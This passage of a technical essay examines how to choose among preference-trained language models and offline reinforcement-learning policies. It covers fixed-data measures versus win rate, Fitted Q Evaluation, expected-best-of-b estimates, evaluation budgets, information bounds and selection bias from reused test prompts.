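where $h$ is any strictly increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

Loss and ranking accuracy on a fixed dataset violate prevalence-consistency because they weight responses by how often they appear in the dataset rather than how often the model generates them. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: A is good, B is mediocre, and C is bad. The dataset records only that A beat B, so C does not appear in it. The reference model gives A and B equal probability, β is 0.1, and the anchor always responds with B. Judges prefer A to B 90% of the time and C to B 10% of the time.

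| | Writes A | Writes B | Writes C | Ranks A above B | DPO loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | Yes | 0.69 | 68% |
| Model 2 | 30% | 3% | 67% | Yes | 0.58 | 35% |

Ranking accuracy does not distinguish between these models, and the loss is lower for the one that usually gives the bad response. A larger held-out set of the same kind would not help unless it happened to contain responses like C.

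The theorem does not determine the choice of prompts, anchor, judge or $h$, and different choices can rank two models differently. A developer who cares most about a model's worst responses would reject the averaging condition. "Preference data alone" is also a narrow standard. AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate does not meet it, because the correction relies on an outside assumption that length should not count.

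For premise 1, the theorem establishes what a developer should want to measure, but it doesn't rule out that something computed on the dataset could predict it. Experiments have to settle that. Zhang and Ranganath say their theory explains the mismatch that Chen and colleagues observed, and they advise choosing DPO checkpoints by some measure other than loss.

This seems to be less of a problem for developers of online methods. Zhang and Ranganath trained models online to maximise several versions of win rate, on two datasets and with four values of β. Across all these runs, better training loss went with a better win rate on test prompts. That loss is calculated from responses the model has just written, so it reflects the model's actual behaviour, unlike a loss on old pairs. In another online run, He and colleagues likewise found that reward and win rate rose together, at least over the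 range they tested. If this holds generally, offline developers depend more on outside judgements to choose a model, as premise 5 requires, but they do not necessarily gain more from those judgements.

### Evidence in favour of fixed-data measures

Meng and colleagues are more optimistic about ranking. They report that SimPO ranks held-out pairs better than DPO does, and connect this with the better responses of the models it trains. One reason to expect this connection is that SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the trained model, multiplied by β, with no reference model. Its ranking therefore uses the same probabilities the model uses to generate text, while DPO's ranking depends on how much those probabilities have changed from the reference model's.

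This compares two methods, though, and a developer choosing a learning rate has to compare runs of one method. SimPO could be better than DPO at both ranking and writing responses even if ranking accuracy were no help in choosing among SimPO runs.

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations on the agent benchmark tau2-bench. The most informative measure for choosing a checkpoint was whether the preferred response had become more likely than under the reference model. This was more useful than ranking accuracy or the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. This makes sense because the gap and the loss can look the same whether the preferred response has become more or less likely.

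Selecting models whose preferred responses become more likely probably doesn't work as a general rule. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preferred responses in the dataset became less likely in every kind of training, including the online runs that improved most. A developer who required a rise would have rejected all of them. The tool-calling result also came from looking back over 16 runs whose benchmark scores were already known, which is easier than picking the best run in advance.

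### Choosing without interaction in offline reinforcement learning

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have worked on this problem for longer, with some success. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained 256 policies on each of several simulated control tasks, such as moving blocks with a robot arm or steering a humanoid body, and tried to rank them from the log alone. They then ran every policy for 100 episodes to check the rankings.

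Their best method was Fitted Q Evaluation. The log consists of steps, each with a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state. For each candidate policy, a network $Q(s,a)$ learns to predict the total future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the candidate from then on, with later rewards discounted. Training goes through the logged steps and moves each prediction towards

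$$r + \gamma\,Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

where $r$ is the logged reward, $s'$ the next state, $\pi(s')$ the action that the candidate would choose there, and $\gamma$ the discount. If the logged reward is 1, the network values the candidate's next action at 4, and the discount is 0.9, the target is 4.6. After many passes, the average of $Q$ over the starting states estimates how well the candidate would do, and the developer picks the candidate with the highest estimate.

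For two algorithms that keep the policy close to the logged behaviour, the rank correlation between estimated and true performance was above 0.9 on most tasks. A third algorithm, D4PG, is free to choose any action its own value estimates favour. On the humanoid tasks, Fitted Q Evaluation ranked D4PG's policies poorly. The estimates D4PG produced during training were even worse there, and could make it look like the best algorithm when it was the worst. These errors arise because the formula uses the value of $\pi(s')$, and the network's estimate of that value is a guess if the log contains nothing like that action. Paine and colleagues also left open how to choose the hyperparameters of the evaluation method itself, which raises the same selection problem again.

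Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, tried another approach at a water treatment plant in Alberta. They tested learning rates in a calibration model, a simulator learned from sensor logs. Their most successful version finds the three logged states most similar to the current one and moves to a state that followed one of them in the log. It therefore only visits states that appear in the log, and it stays realistic over thousands of steps, while simulators made from neural networks tended to break down within about 100. The nearest-neighbour versions generally ranked the learning rates correctly, and the neural networks did not.

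The task was much easier than choosing a language model. The system at the plant only predicted sensor readings and controlled nothing, so the simulator never had to predict the effects of actions nobody had taken. The simulator also had trouble when conditions changed, because it could imitate a general shift in the plant's behaviour but not the particular shift in a given month. Coblin and colleagues call their results a proof of concept.

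### What a version for language models would need

Fitted Q Evaluation has a counterpart in preference training. For a single chat response, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and there is no next state. The second term of the target therefore disappears, and $Q$ only has to predict how good a response is, as a reward model does. The developer would fit a reward model to the training pairs, have each candidate answer a set of prompts, and keep the candidate with the highest average score. This is the search with a reward model discussed earlier. It needs fresh responses, so it would not make measures taken on the dataset itself more reliable, but it would let a team select a model without outside judgements.

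A reward model could pick the best candidate only if it could judge the candidates' responses, including those unlike anything in the dataset. Tang and colleagues tested their preference model on responses from an online run. It classified them considerably better than the trained policies did, but its accuracy fell as the run moved away from the dataset. The policies' own probabilities are a poor substitute for a reward model. Tang and colleagues found that policies could not rank their own samples better than chance. When He and colleagues ranked pairs of fresh responses by the DPO gap, the rankings agreed with GPT-5.2 on 60% of pairs early in training and 55% at the end.

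Even a strong reward model may not separate close candidates. He et al. scored five methods on another dataset with both GPT-5.2 and Skywork-RM-V2, an off-the-shelf reward model. The same methods ranked best and worst under both, but DPO ranked fourth under the reward model and second under GPT-5.2. With 1,000 prompts, some of that difference is noise, but the candidates in a hyperparameter search may be no further apart than these methods.

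*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) has the more ambitious aim of estimating how people would rate one model from their rankings of another model's responses. The classic method weights each logged response by how much more likely the new model is to write it than the old one was. Paine and colleagues note that such weights can make estimates vary wildly, and long text makes this worse. If the new model gives each of 200 tokens just 2% more probability than the old one did, the response gets a weight of about 52. The method also requires the old model's probabilities, which a developer cannot compute for the Anthropic dialogues because nobody outside Anthropic knows which model wrote them.

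Mahadik and colleagues published benchmark scores for every configuration in the grids they trained, so those grids would be a good place to test selection by a reward model. But they lacked the storage to release the trained models, so anyone who wanted new responses from them would have to repeat the training.

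## How much a hyperparameter search adds

If no measure taken on the dataset reliably picks the best model, a team has to test models on fresh responses, and its published score then depends partly on how many models it tests. Premise 4 leaves open how far the best score exceeds the average. That gap depends on the number of candidates and how widely their scores differ, and a team can estimate it from runs it has already finished.

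### The expected best of b candidates

Suppose a team draws configurations at random from a fixed range, trains a model with each and scores it. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that a model trained this way scores $v$ or less. The best of $b$ models scores $v$ or less only if all $b$ of them do. Since the draws are independent, that happens with probability $F(v)^b$. Averaging over every value the best score might take gives

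$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \int v \, dF^b(v),$$

where $dF^b(v)$ is the probability that the best score falls at $v$.

Nobody knows $F$, but $N$ finished runs give an estimate of it, namely the share of runs that scored $v$ or less. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, $v_1 \le \dots \le v_N$, the integral becomes a sum:

$$\hat\theta_b = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^b - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^b\right].$$

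The bracket is the chance that $v_i$ is the best of $b$ random draws from the list.

Suppose four runs scored 10, 12, 15 and 20. For $b=1$, each score has a weight of 1/4 and the expected best is the average, 14.25. For $b=2$, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best is 16.31. For $b=4$, the top score has a weight of 175/256, or 68%, and the expected best is 18.22. Testing a second model adds about two points, and testing two more adds slightly less.

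The answer for $b=4$ is below 20 because the formula allows the same run to be drawn more than once. It treats the four scores as a sample of what the search can produce, and four new runs might all score below 20. Counting only sets of different runs instead gives 14.25, 17 and 20 for $b=1$, 2 and 4.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared the two estimates on simulated searches of 30 runs with known answers. The estimate without repeats is correct on average. The estimate with repeats is somewhat too low, but it varies less from one search to the next and was closer to the truth overall. They then ran 100 trials for each of two text classifiers and resampled them to imitate searches of 15 to 30 trials. The estimate without repeats ranked the worse classifier higher more often, so they recommend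 the one with repeats, which is the formula above.

The same five researchers had introduced the method in *Show Your Work* (2019). A single round of random search gives the expected result for every smaller budget, with no further training. Later work plots this result against $b$ as a tuning curve. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) adds confidence bands and argues for using the median, which is the score $m$ at which $F(m)^b = 1/2$. For twenty candidates, the median winner is at the 96.6th percentile of all configurations in the range, compared with the 50th percentile for a single configuration picked at random.

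If the scores follow a bell curve, the number of candidates determines how many standard deviations the expected best is above the average: 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.87 for twenty and 2.23 for forty-eight. With a standard deviation of 2 points, picking the best of twenty models adds about 3.7 points to the reported score, and testing another twenty-eight adds only 0.7. These are increases in the measured score, so they include any luck on the test prompts.

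### The online evaluation budget

In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022) brought this method to offline reinforcement learning. They define the online evaluation budget, $B$, as the number of trained policies a developer may try out in the environment. Papers usually report the best policy from the whole search, so their budget equals the number of runs.

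Kurenkov and Kolesnikov reanalysed published results from NeoRL, an earlier benchmark. In their main example, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward. Behavioural cloning copies the actions in the log, while conservative Q-learning (CQL) estimates the value of actions and lowers its estimates for those the log does not support. The table gives the expected best score at each budget for these two algorithms and three others.

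| Algorithm | B=1 | B=2 | B=3 | B=4 | B=8 | Best of all runs | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1794 | 2057 | 2179 | – | – | 2179 | 3 |
| CQL | 1773 | 1954 | 2072 | 2161 | 2391 | 2832 | 30 |
| PLAS | 1475 | 1833 | 1996 | 2096 | 2316 | 2507 | 15 |
| CRR | 1013 | 1339 | 1477 | 1545 | 1636 | 1668 | 12 |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1148 | 1318 | 1439 | 1691 | 1795 | 12 |

CQL's best score of 2832 is 653 points higher than behavioural cloning's 2179, but CQL had 30 runs and behavioural cloning had 3. With three runs each, behavioural cloning leads by 107 points. These data don't show how it would have done with 30. A typical paper would print only the best score for each algorithm, and a reader would conclude that CQL is much better.

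CRR is ahead of BREMEN by 106 points at a budget of four, but BREMEN is ahead by 55 at a budget of eight. Unequal searches cannot explain the reversal, since both algorithms had 12 runs. BREMEN's configurations are worse on average, but its best ones are better. Which algorithm to use therefore depends on how many policies someone can test, and the best score alone doesn't show this.

The point at which CQL overtakes behavioural cloning is less certain than the table suggests. Each algorithm's expected best at its full budget equals its top score, which happens only when the calculation excludes repeats, but Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's text describes the version that allows them. From the table, the three behavioural cloning runs must have scored about 1390, 1813 and 2179. With repeats allowed, behavioural cloning's expected best of three falls to about 2055 and CQL's falls only to about 2060,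 so CQL is level at three tests, though behavioural cloning still leads at one and two. An average over three runs is weak evidence under either calculation.

Better evidence comes from Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's own experiments on building energy, stock trading and industrial control. They gave every algorithm the same number of configurations and averaged each policy's score over 100 episodes and three random seeds. Behavioural cloning was again competitive at small budgets. One likely reason is that it had three settings to vary while CQL had ten, so a randomly drawn configuration was less likely to be a bad one. They also say that the budget matters more for offline algorithms than for online ones. This would support premise 5, but they compared only offline algorithms.

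A budget also changes what a developer needs from an offline measure such as Fitted Q Evaluation. Researchers usually grade these measures by rank correlation, as Paine and colleagues did, but Kurenkov and Kolesnikov use an example with ten policies to show how this can mislead. One measure ranks the best two policies correctly and reverses the other eight. Its rank correlation with the true order is −0.02, yet its top-ranked policy is the best one. Another reverses the top five and ranks the rest correctly. Its correlation is 0.76, but a developer would have to test five policies to find the best. In Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's experiments, no measure was best at every budget, and with small budgets, choosing policies at random sometimes did as well as Fitted Q Evaluation.

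### How many trials are enough

In the largest study of the question, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, generally running about 200 trials for each pair of algorithm and dataset. They then asked how many trials a smaller search would have needed to reach the same results.

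On tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. So a team can find a good policy well before it can tell which algorithm is best, and a comparison may still be unreliable after more tuning has stopped raising the scores. On Atari games, the ranking was fairly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

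Tuning also changed the published ranking of algorithms. On 49 datasets, Omi and colleagues ran the original code of several algorithms with the recommended or closest available settings and compared the results with their own tuned models. After tuning, the algorithm IQL overtook BCQ. Behavioural cloning, which often ranks near the bottom of earlier leaderboards, finished around the middle on continuous tasks, and a version that trains only on the better part of the log came first on Atari. So small budgets don't fully explain why behavioural cloning did well in Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's data.

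Omi and colleagues point out that training now often takes more resources than evaluation. This is also true of most preference training. Automatic benchmarks take few enough resources that a team can test every model it trains, so its online evaluation budget is usually as large as its search.

### When each trial is a single noisy episode

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov count each policy as one unit of budget, no matter how many episodes it takes to measure its average performance. On a physical robot, running those episodes may be the main burden, so Jackson and colleagues count episodes instead.

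For each algorithm and dataset, they draw 20 configurations from the ranges in the algorithm's original papers and train a policy with each. They run every policy for many episodes and save the score of each episode. They can then simulate tuning from the saved scores without running the policies again.

Jackson and colleagues start each simulated rollout by picking 8 of the 20 policies at random. A bandit, an algorithm for dividing a limited number of trials among several options, then chooses one policy to try and receives the score of a single saved episode. It chooses the policy with the highest sum of its average score so far and a bonus that is larger for policies tried less often. After any number of trials, Jackson and colleagues record the true average of the policy that the bandit estimates to be best. They repeat this 500 times and plot the mean. Because they record the chosen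 policy's true average instead of the scores that led to its selection, the rise in this curve measures selection gain without selection bias.

No algorithm did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC had the top score on five of them for at least one number of trials, and IQL on four. On every task other than locomotion, the three algorithms that learn a simulator from the log ranked sixth or lower out of ten and never beat behavioural cloning, however many trials the bandit had. Their original papers had tested them only on locomotion, with hyperparameters tuned for it, so this weakness did not show in the published scores.

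More evaluation did not always help. Some curves dipped after the first few trials, and Jackson and colleagues traced one dip to what they call distractor policies. The ReBRAC policies trained on one Hopper dataset included a cluster with mediocre average scores whose best episodes beat those of policies with higher averages. After only one episode from each policy, a bandit can easily select a policy from this cluster because of a lucky episode.

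A small example reproduces the dip. Suppose five of eight policies always score 80. The other three are distractors that score 100 in 40% of episodes and 20 in the rest, for an average of 52. After one trial, the bandit has data on only one policy and has to pick it, so the expected quality of its choice is the average over all eight, 69.5. After one trial of each policy, the chance that at least one distractor has scored 100 is $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%. The bandit then picks such a distractor, so the expected quality falls to 58. With many more trials, the bandit's estimates of the averages become accurate and the expected quality rises to 80. Doubling the number of policies of each kind lowers the expected quality after one trial each to about 53. Jackson and colleagues likewise found that the dip grew when they sampled more policies, and they advise limiting the number of candidates to suit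 the number of trials available.

Language-model evaluation is less prone to this problem. When each judgement is a win or a loss, a worse model is never more likely than a better one to win on a randomly chosen prompt, so it cannot have the rare high scores of a distractor. Scores out of ten could create distractors, particularly if a team screens many models on a few prompts each. The average over all 805 AlpacaEval prompts is precise enough that a model as far behind as the distractors above would almost never win.

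*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts how many trials the bandit needs to match TOReL, a method that selects hyperparameters without any interaction. For policies trained with ReBRAC, the bandit needed many trials to find good settings reliably, and on one walking task it did not match TOReL within the budget tested. So in control tasks, a good offline measure can replace a fair amount of online evaluation, but preference training has no offline measure with a comparable record.

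### How much information a choice carries

Choosing among finished models conveys only a few bits of information, however many judgements the choice rests on. Suppose a team trains 48 configurations and has a judge compare each model's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts with the baseline's. This produces $48 \times 805 = 38{,}640$ judgements. Someone who has the 48 trained models but none of the judgements needs only the winner's number to release the right model, and that number fits in six binary digits.

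The exact limit follows from the definition of entropy, the average number of bits needed to state an outcome. Let $S$ stand for the judgements and $T$ for the team's choice among $K$ finished models. Then

$$I(T; S) \le H(T) \le \log_2 K.$$

Choosing one of 48 candidates reveals at most $\log_2 48$, or about 5.6, bits about the judgements, which is one bit for every 6,900 judgements. This bound does not depend on how many prompts the team uses or how good the judge is. More generally, an analysis whose output can be compressed to $k$ bits reveals at most $k$ bits about its data (Smith, 2017, *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*).

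The true figure is often lower, because the entropy reaches $\log K$ only when every candidate is equally likely to win (Russo and Zou, 2015, *How much does your data exploration overfit?*). If a standard configuration wins 90% of the time and the other 47 of 48 share the remaining 10%, the choice carries about one bit.

If the team trained on the judgements instead, the limit would be one bit per judgement, or 38,640 bits in total. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) counts information the same way for reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. When a model samples $k$ answers to a prompt, the text of the answers is mostly noise, and the useful information is in the rewards, which provide at most $k$ bits.

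Models may retain much less than the limit. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures the information stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adds to a frozen model. In one experiment, supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, while GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, stored about 57 at the same accuracy. These figures leave out what the adapter learned about the task in general, so they understate what training conveyed. Still, they suggest that comparing 38,640 bits with 5.6 exaggerates the practical difference between learning from judgements and using them for selection.

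A developer can also divide a fixed number of online interactions between finding out which policy is best and improving one of them. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this trade-off, starting with several policies trained offline. Fine-tuning can produce a policy that was not among the original candidates, so $\log_2 K$ no longer limits what the interactions contribute.

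### Why a few bits can move a score a long way

A bit is worth more when the models it distinguishes differ more in win rate. Suppose half of the 48 configurations have too high a learning rate and produce models that win 10% of comparisons, while the other half produce models that win 30%. A random choice wins 20% on average. One bit is enough to identify the better half, and choosing from that half raises the average to 30%. If all 48 models instead have win rates between 29.5% and 30.5%, the full 5.6 bits cannot add more than about half a percentage point.

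Russo and Zou proved an inequality that makes this precise. If the candidates' values vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ and have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, a choice that carries $I$ bits about those values can raise the expected value by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 I \ln 2}.$$

They use it to limit how much luck can inflate a selected result, but the proof also holds when the values are the true qualities of randomly drawn configurations. For 5.6 bits, the limit is 2.8 standard deviations, and perfect selection achieves 2.2 when the values are normally distributed. The 38,640 judgements can therefore add at most 1.4 points on average if the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of half a point, and at most 28 points if the standard deviation is 10 points.

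Results from Omi and colleagues suggest that scores usually differ widely among the worst configurations in a search but only a little among the best. They compared the variation in scores between configurations with the variation between random seeds for the same configuration. The variation between configurations was larger in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and in 83% after they removed outlying configurations. Among the best quarter of configurations, however, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

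Most of the gain from a search comes from avoiding bad configurations, which takes only one or two bits of information. Choosing within the top quarter takes the remaining bits and adds much less, because the winner may owe its lead to a lucky seed. A released model keeps the benefit of that seed, but someone applying the published method with a different seed would not get it.

These are control tasks, and nobody has run a study of comparable size on preference training. Bad configurations are a danger there too, since the worst ones in the grids that Mahadik and colleagues trained left the model worse than it was before training. A team with good defaults from an earlier project has already avoided most of those failures, so its own search will add less.

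### Several rounds of search

The limit of $\log_2 K$ bits assumes that the team fixes all its candidates before seeing any results. Most searches instead use early results to choose later candidates. For example, a team may try several learning rates, see that the lowest did best, and design the next set of runs around it.

Suppose the team runs its 48 tests in three rounds of 16 and builds each new set of models around the previous round's winner. Each of the 16 possible first-round winners leads to a different second set, and each possible second-round winner leads to a different third set. The search could have ended at any of $16^3 = 4{,}096$ models, even though the team trained only 48 of them, so its final choice can carry 12 bits instead of 5.6.

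The figure grows if the team uses more than the winner's identity. A complete ranking of 16 models can carry $\log_2(16!)$, or about 44 bits. If the team designs each new set from the full ranking of the previous one, the three rounds together can provide about 92 bits. Developers who read the responses can learn still more, for example that the model repeats itself or refuses too often, and may then change the loss or the training data. Russo and Zou proved that the information adds up over the rounds, where each round adds what its results reveal beyond what the analyst already knew.

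Software can redesign a search in the same way. For part of their tuning, Omi and colleagues used the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, an algorithm that models how the good configurations so far differ from the bad ones and tries more like the good ones. The expected-maximum formula does not strictly apply to such a search, because later candidates come from a better distribution than earlier ones. The online evaluation budget does not reflect this difference either, since it is 48 whether the team tests its models in one round or three.

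With enough rounds, selection is effectively online training. A team could make two slightly altered copies of a model, have a judge compare their responses, keep the better copy and repeat this 10,000 times. Each round adds at most one bit of feedback, so the final model could contain up to 10,000 bits of feedback on its own responses.

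## Reused test prompts: real improvement and fitting to the benchmark

The winner of a hyperparameter search is usually a better model than the average candidate, but its score is usually also inflated by luck with the test prompts. On new prompts of the same kind, it would keep the part of its lead that comes from being better (the selection gain) but lose the part that comes from luck (the selection bias). A published score includes both, and readers can't tell from the score alone how much each contributes.

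### Splitting the winner's lead

Imagine that a team trains 48 models and scores them all on 805 prompts. Their true win rates, meaning the rates they would have over an unlimited supply of similar prompts, average 30% and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_t$. Luck adds an error to each score, with a standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of about 1.6 points at this win rate. If the errors are independent, the best of 48 measured scores is on average 2.23 standard deviations above the mean, and its lead divides in proportion to the two variances:

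$$\text{gain} = \frac{2.23\,\sigma_t^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{2.23\,\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}}.$$

Simulating this search many times would give the following averages, in percentage points (the parts may not add up exactly because of rounding).

| Spread of true win rates ($\sigma_t$) | Winner's measured lead | Selection gain | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
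| 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 1.1 |

The team would publish a win rate of 33.8% for a model that wins about 30.3% on new prompts if the spread is half a point. With a spread of 5 points, the lead would be much larger, and nearly all of it would be real improvement.

If a few failed models account for most of the spread, the selection is effectively among the good ones, and the bias is closer to the value in the top row than the overall spread would suggest.

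Some of the selection gain may also depend on the judge. Suppose that in the middle row, where the true win rates have a variance of 4, 3 comes from qualities that any sensible judge would reward and 1 from features that only this judge rewards, such as headings and bullet points. The 5.7-point lead then contains 2.6 points that would remain under another judge, 0.9 that would appear only under this one, and 2.3 of luck. Testing on new prompts would remove the luck but leave the 0.9 points, because the model really does score higher with this judge. Selecting with an unlimited number of prompts would also remove the luck, but the judge-specific part would grow to 1.1 points, because selection would more reliably pick models that score well with this judge.

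Judges differ enough for this to matter. Changing the judge, or only its instructions, changed the ranking of methods in experiments by Rafailov and colleagues and by He and colleagues. Neither group measured how much of the gain from a hyperparameter search disappears under a new judge, so the split between 2.6 and 0.9 is only an illustration.

### Bounds for candidates fixed in advance

If a team fixes a model before scoring it, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured win rate is likely to be from the true one. Covering 48 models at once requires a wider margin, because each model is another chance for an unusually large error. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state the combined result for any list of candidates that someone could write down before seeing the test data. With $K$ candidates and $n$ prompts, there is a probability of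 at least $1-\delta$ that every measured score is within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value.

At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. For one model, $\ln 40$ is 3.69. Dividing that by twice the 805 prompts and taking the square root gives a margin of 0.048, or 4.8 points. For 48 models, $\ln 1920$ is 7.56 and the margin is 6.9 points. Doubling the number of models to 96 widens the margin only to 7.2 points, because that number enters through a logarithm. The number of prompts affects the margin much more, but the team would need about 37,800 of them to guarantee that all 48 scores are within one point.

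The 6.9-point figure covers all but 5% of cases. A proof in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) bounds the expected size of the largest error by $\sqrt{\ln(2K)/(2n)}$, which is 5.3 points here, so the winner's expected bias is at most 5.3 points. If all 48 models had a true win rate of exactly 50% and independent errors, the bias would average about 3.9 points.

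These figures are worst cases. Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that each verdict is scored between 0 and 1, so it has to cover the noisiest win rate, 50%, and it is loose even there. The usual normal approximation gives a margin of 3.5 points for one model at 50% and 2.1 points at 10%. The formula for 48 models also adds up their risks as if no two large errors occurred together, although similar models tend to win and lose on the same prompts.

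Shared prompts make comparisons more precise for the same reason. If the 805 prompts happen to be hard, every score falls and the order stays the same. Suppose two models each win 30% of the time. If their wins were unrelated, exactly one would win on 42% of prompts, and the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 2.3 points. If exactly one wins on only 10% of prompts, the standard error is 1.1 points. If exactly one wins on 21%, the bias in the middle row of the table falls from 2.3 points to 1.3, and the gain rises from 3.5 to 3.9 because the better models are easier to identify with less noise.

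Bertran and colleagues credit Mania and others with showing in 2019 that image classification models in realistic workflows make very similar predictions, which tightens the bounds. Two language models from one search may agree less often than two classifiers, because sampling at a nonzero temperature produces different text each time and a judge's verdict on a close pair may change.

### Building a high score out of feedback

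The bounds for $K$ candidates no longer hold once a team uses scores to design new candidates. Suppose two finished models each win 30% of comparisons, and their wins are independent. On about 338 of the 805 prompts, one wins and the other loses. An analyst builds 100 routers, each of which uses a random rule to send every prompt to one of the two models. No router is truly better than the two models, but the best of the 100 will score about 2.9 points above average by chance.

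The analyst can get a higher score by combining routers. About fifty of them score above average, meaning each picked the winning model on slightly more than half of the 338 disputed prompts. A final router that follows the majority of these fifty combines their small advantages, so it picks the winner on about 62% of the disputed prompts and gains 5 points. With 1,000 routers, the best single one gains 3.7 points and the majority gains about 14. On new prompts, all of these routers would still win 30%.

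The margin for 101 fixed candidates does not apply to the final router, because nobody could have listed it before the scores came in. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show that if $k$ bits describe everything the analyst has learned from the test data, then at most $2^k$ different final candidates were possible, and the bound holds with $2^k$ in place of $K$. Knowing whether each of 100 routers beat the average takes 100 bits, which raises the margin to 21 points.

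The same count applies to a hyperparameter search in several rounds. For 48 models tested in three rounds of 16, the margin is 8.6 points if each round builds only on the previous winner and about 20 if it uses the full ranking, compared with 6.9 for a single round. These figures are upper limits on the error, not estimates of its likely size, because a team that narrows down a learning rate is not trying to exploit luck.

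An analyst can fool themselves without trying, though. In Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, an imaginary analyst has $n$ data points, each with $d$ attributes that are pure noise with mean zero. The analyst looks for a weighted combination of attributes whose average is above zero. A natural approach is to check whether each attribute's average in the sample is positive or negative, give each a weight of the same size and the matching sign, and measure the result on the same data. The true average is zero for every choice of weights, but the measured one is expected to be

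$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 points and 10,000 attributes, this is 0.8 standard deviations. Weights chosen in advance would give an error of about 0.01.

The paper on holdout reuse simulates the same mistake more realistically. The analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst keeps the attributes whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and is large enough in both, then has the 500 with the strongest training correlations vote on the label. Over 100 repetitions, the classifier averaged over 63% accuracy on the held-out examples and about 50% on fresh ones. The held-out examples had already been used to choose the attributes, so they no longer provided an independent test.

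Dwork and colleagues also worked out how large a test set has to be. For $m$ questions fixed in advance, the number of examples needed to keep the error within $\tau$ grows as $\log m/\tau^2$. If each question can depend on earlier answers and the answers are exact averages over the test set, the number needed grows in proportion to $m$ in the worst case. Adding noise to the answers reduces this growth to roughly $\sqrt{m}$. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 doubles the number of examples needed when the questions are fixed, multiplies it by at least ten when they are adaptive and the answers are noisy, and multiplies it by a hundred in the worst case when the answers are exact.

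### What ordinary tuning does

Researchers have not seen damage on this scale in practice. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues noted that on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, scores on the reused test set were often higher than scores on a fresh one. But a later study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, which Bertran and colleagues summarise, found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

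The best-known evidence comes from Recht and others, who built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original collection procedures. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet. Models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, in a nearly linear relationship. If years of reuse had caused the drops, those gains should have shrunk or disappeared on the new images. Most of the drop is probably due to distribution shift, meaning that the new images differed from the old ones despite the matching procedure. The near-linear relationship rules out large-scale fitting to the test set, but a selection bias of half a point would be hard to see beside a drop of 10%.

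Fregonara and colleagues let the tuner use the test set directly and measured smaller biases. They used five classification tasks: MNIST-1D (a simplified digit-recognition task), CIFAR-10, and three language tasks from the GLUE benchmark. For each task, they made 30 runs with each of eight models. In each run, they drew a new split of the data, trained 30 random configurations, and picked the one with the highest validation accuracy and the one with the highest test accuracy. They then compared these two on the test set. In all, they trained 36,000 models.

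The validation and test sets were the same size, so each was equally good at finding a strong configuration. The configuration selected on the validation set and the one selected on the test set should be equally good on average, so the gap between their test scores measures only selection bias, not any real gain from selection. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Task | Test examples | Average gap over eight models | Range across models |
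|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | about 509 | 1.8 | 1.26 to 2.81 |
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 1.1 | 0.72 to 1.56 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | about 750 | 1.3 | 0.99 to 1.58 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | about 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.18 |

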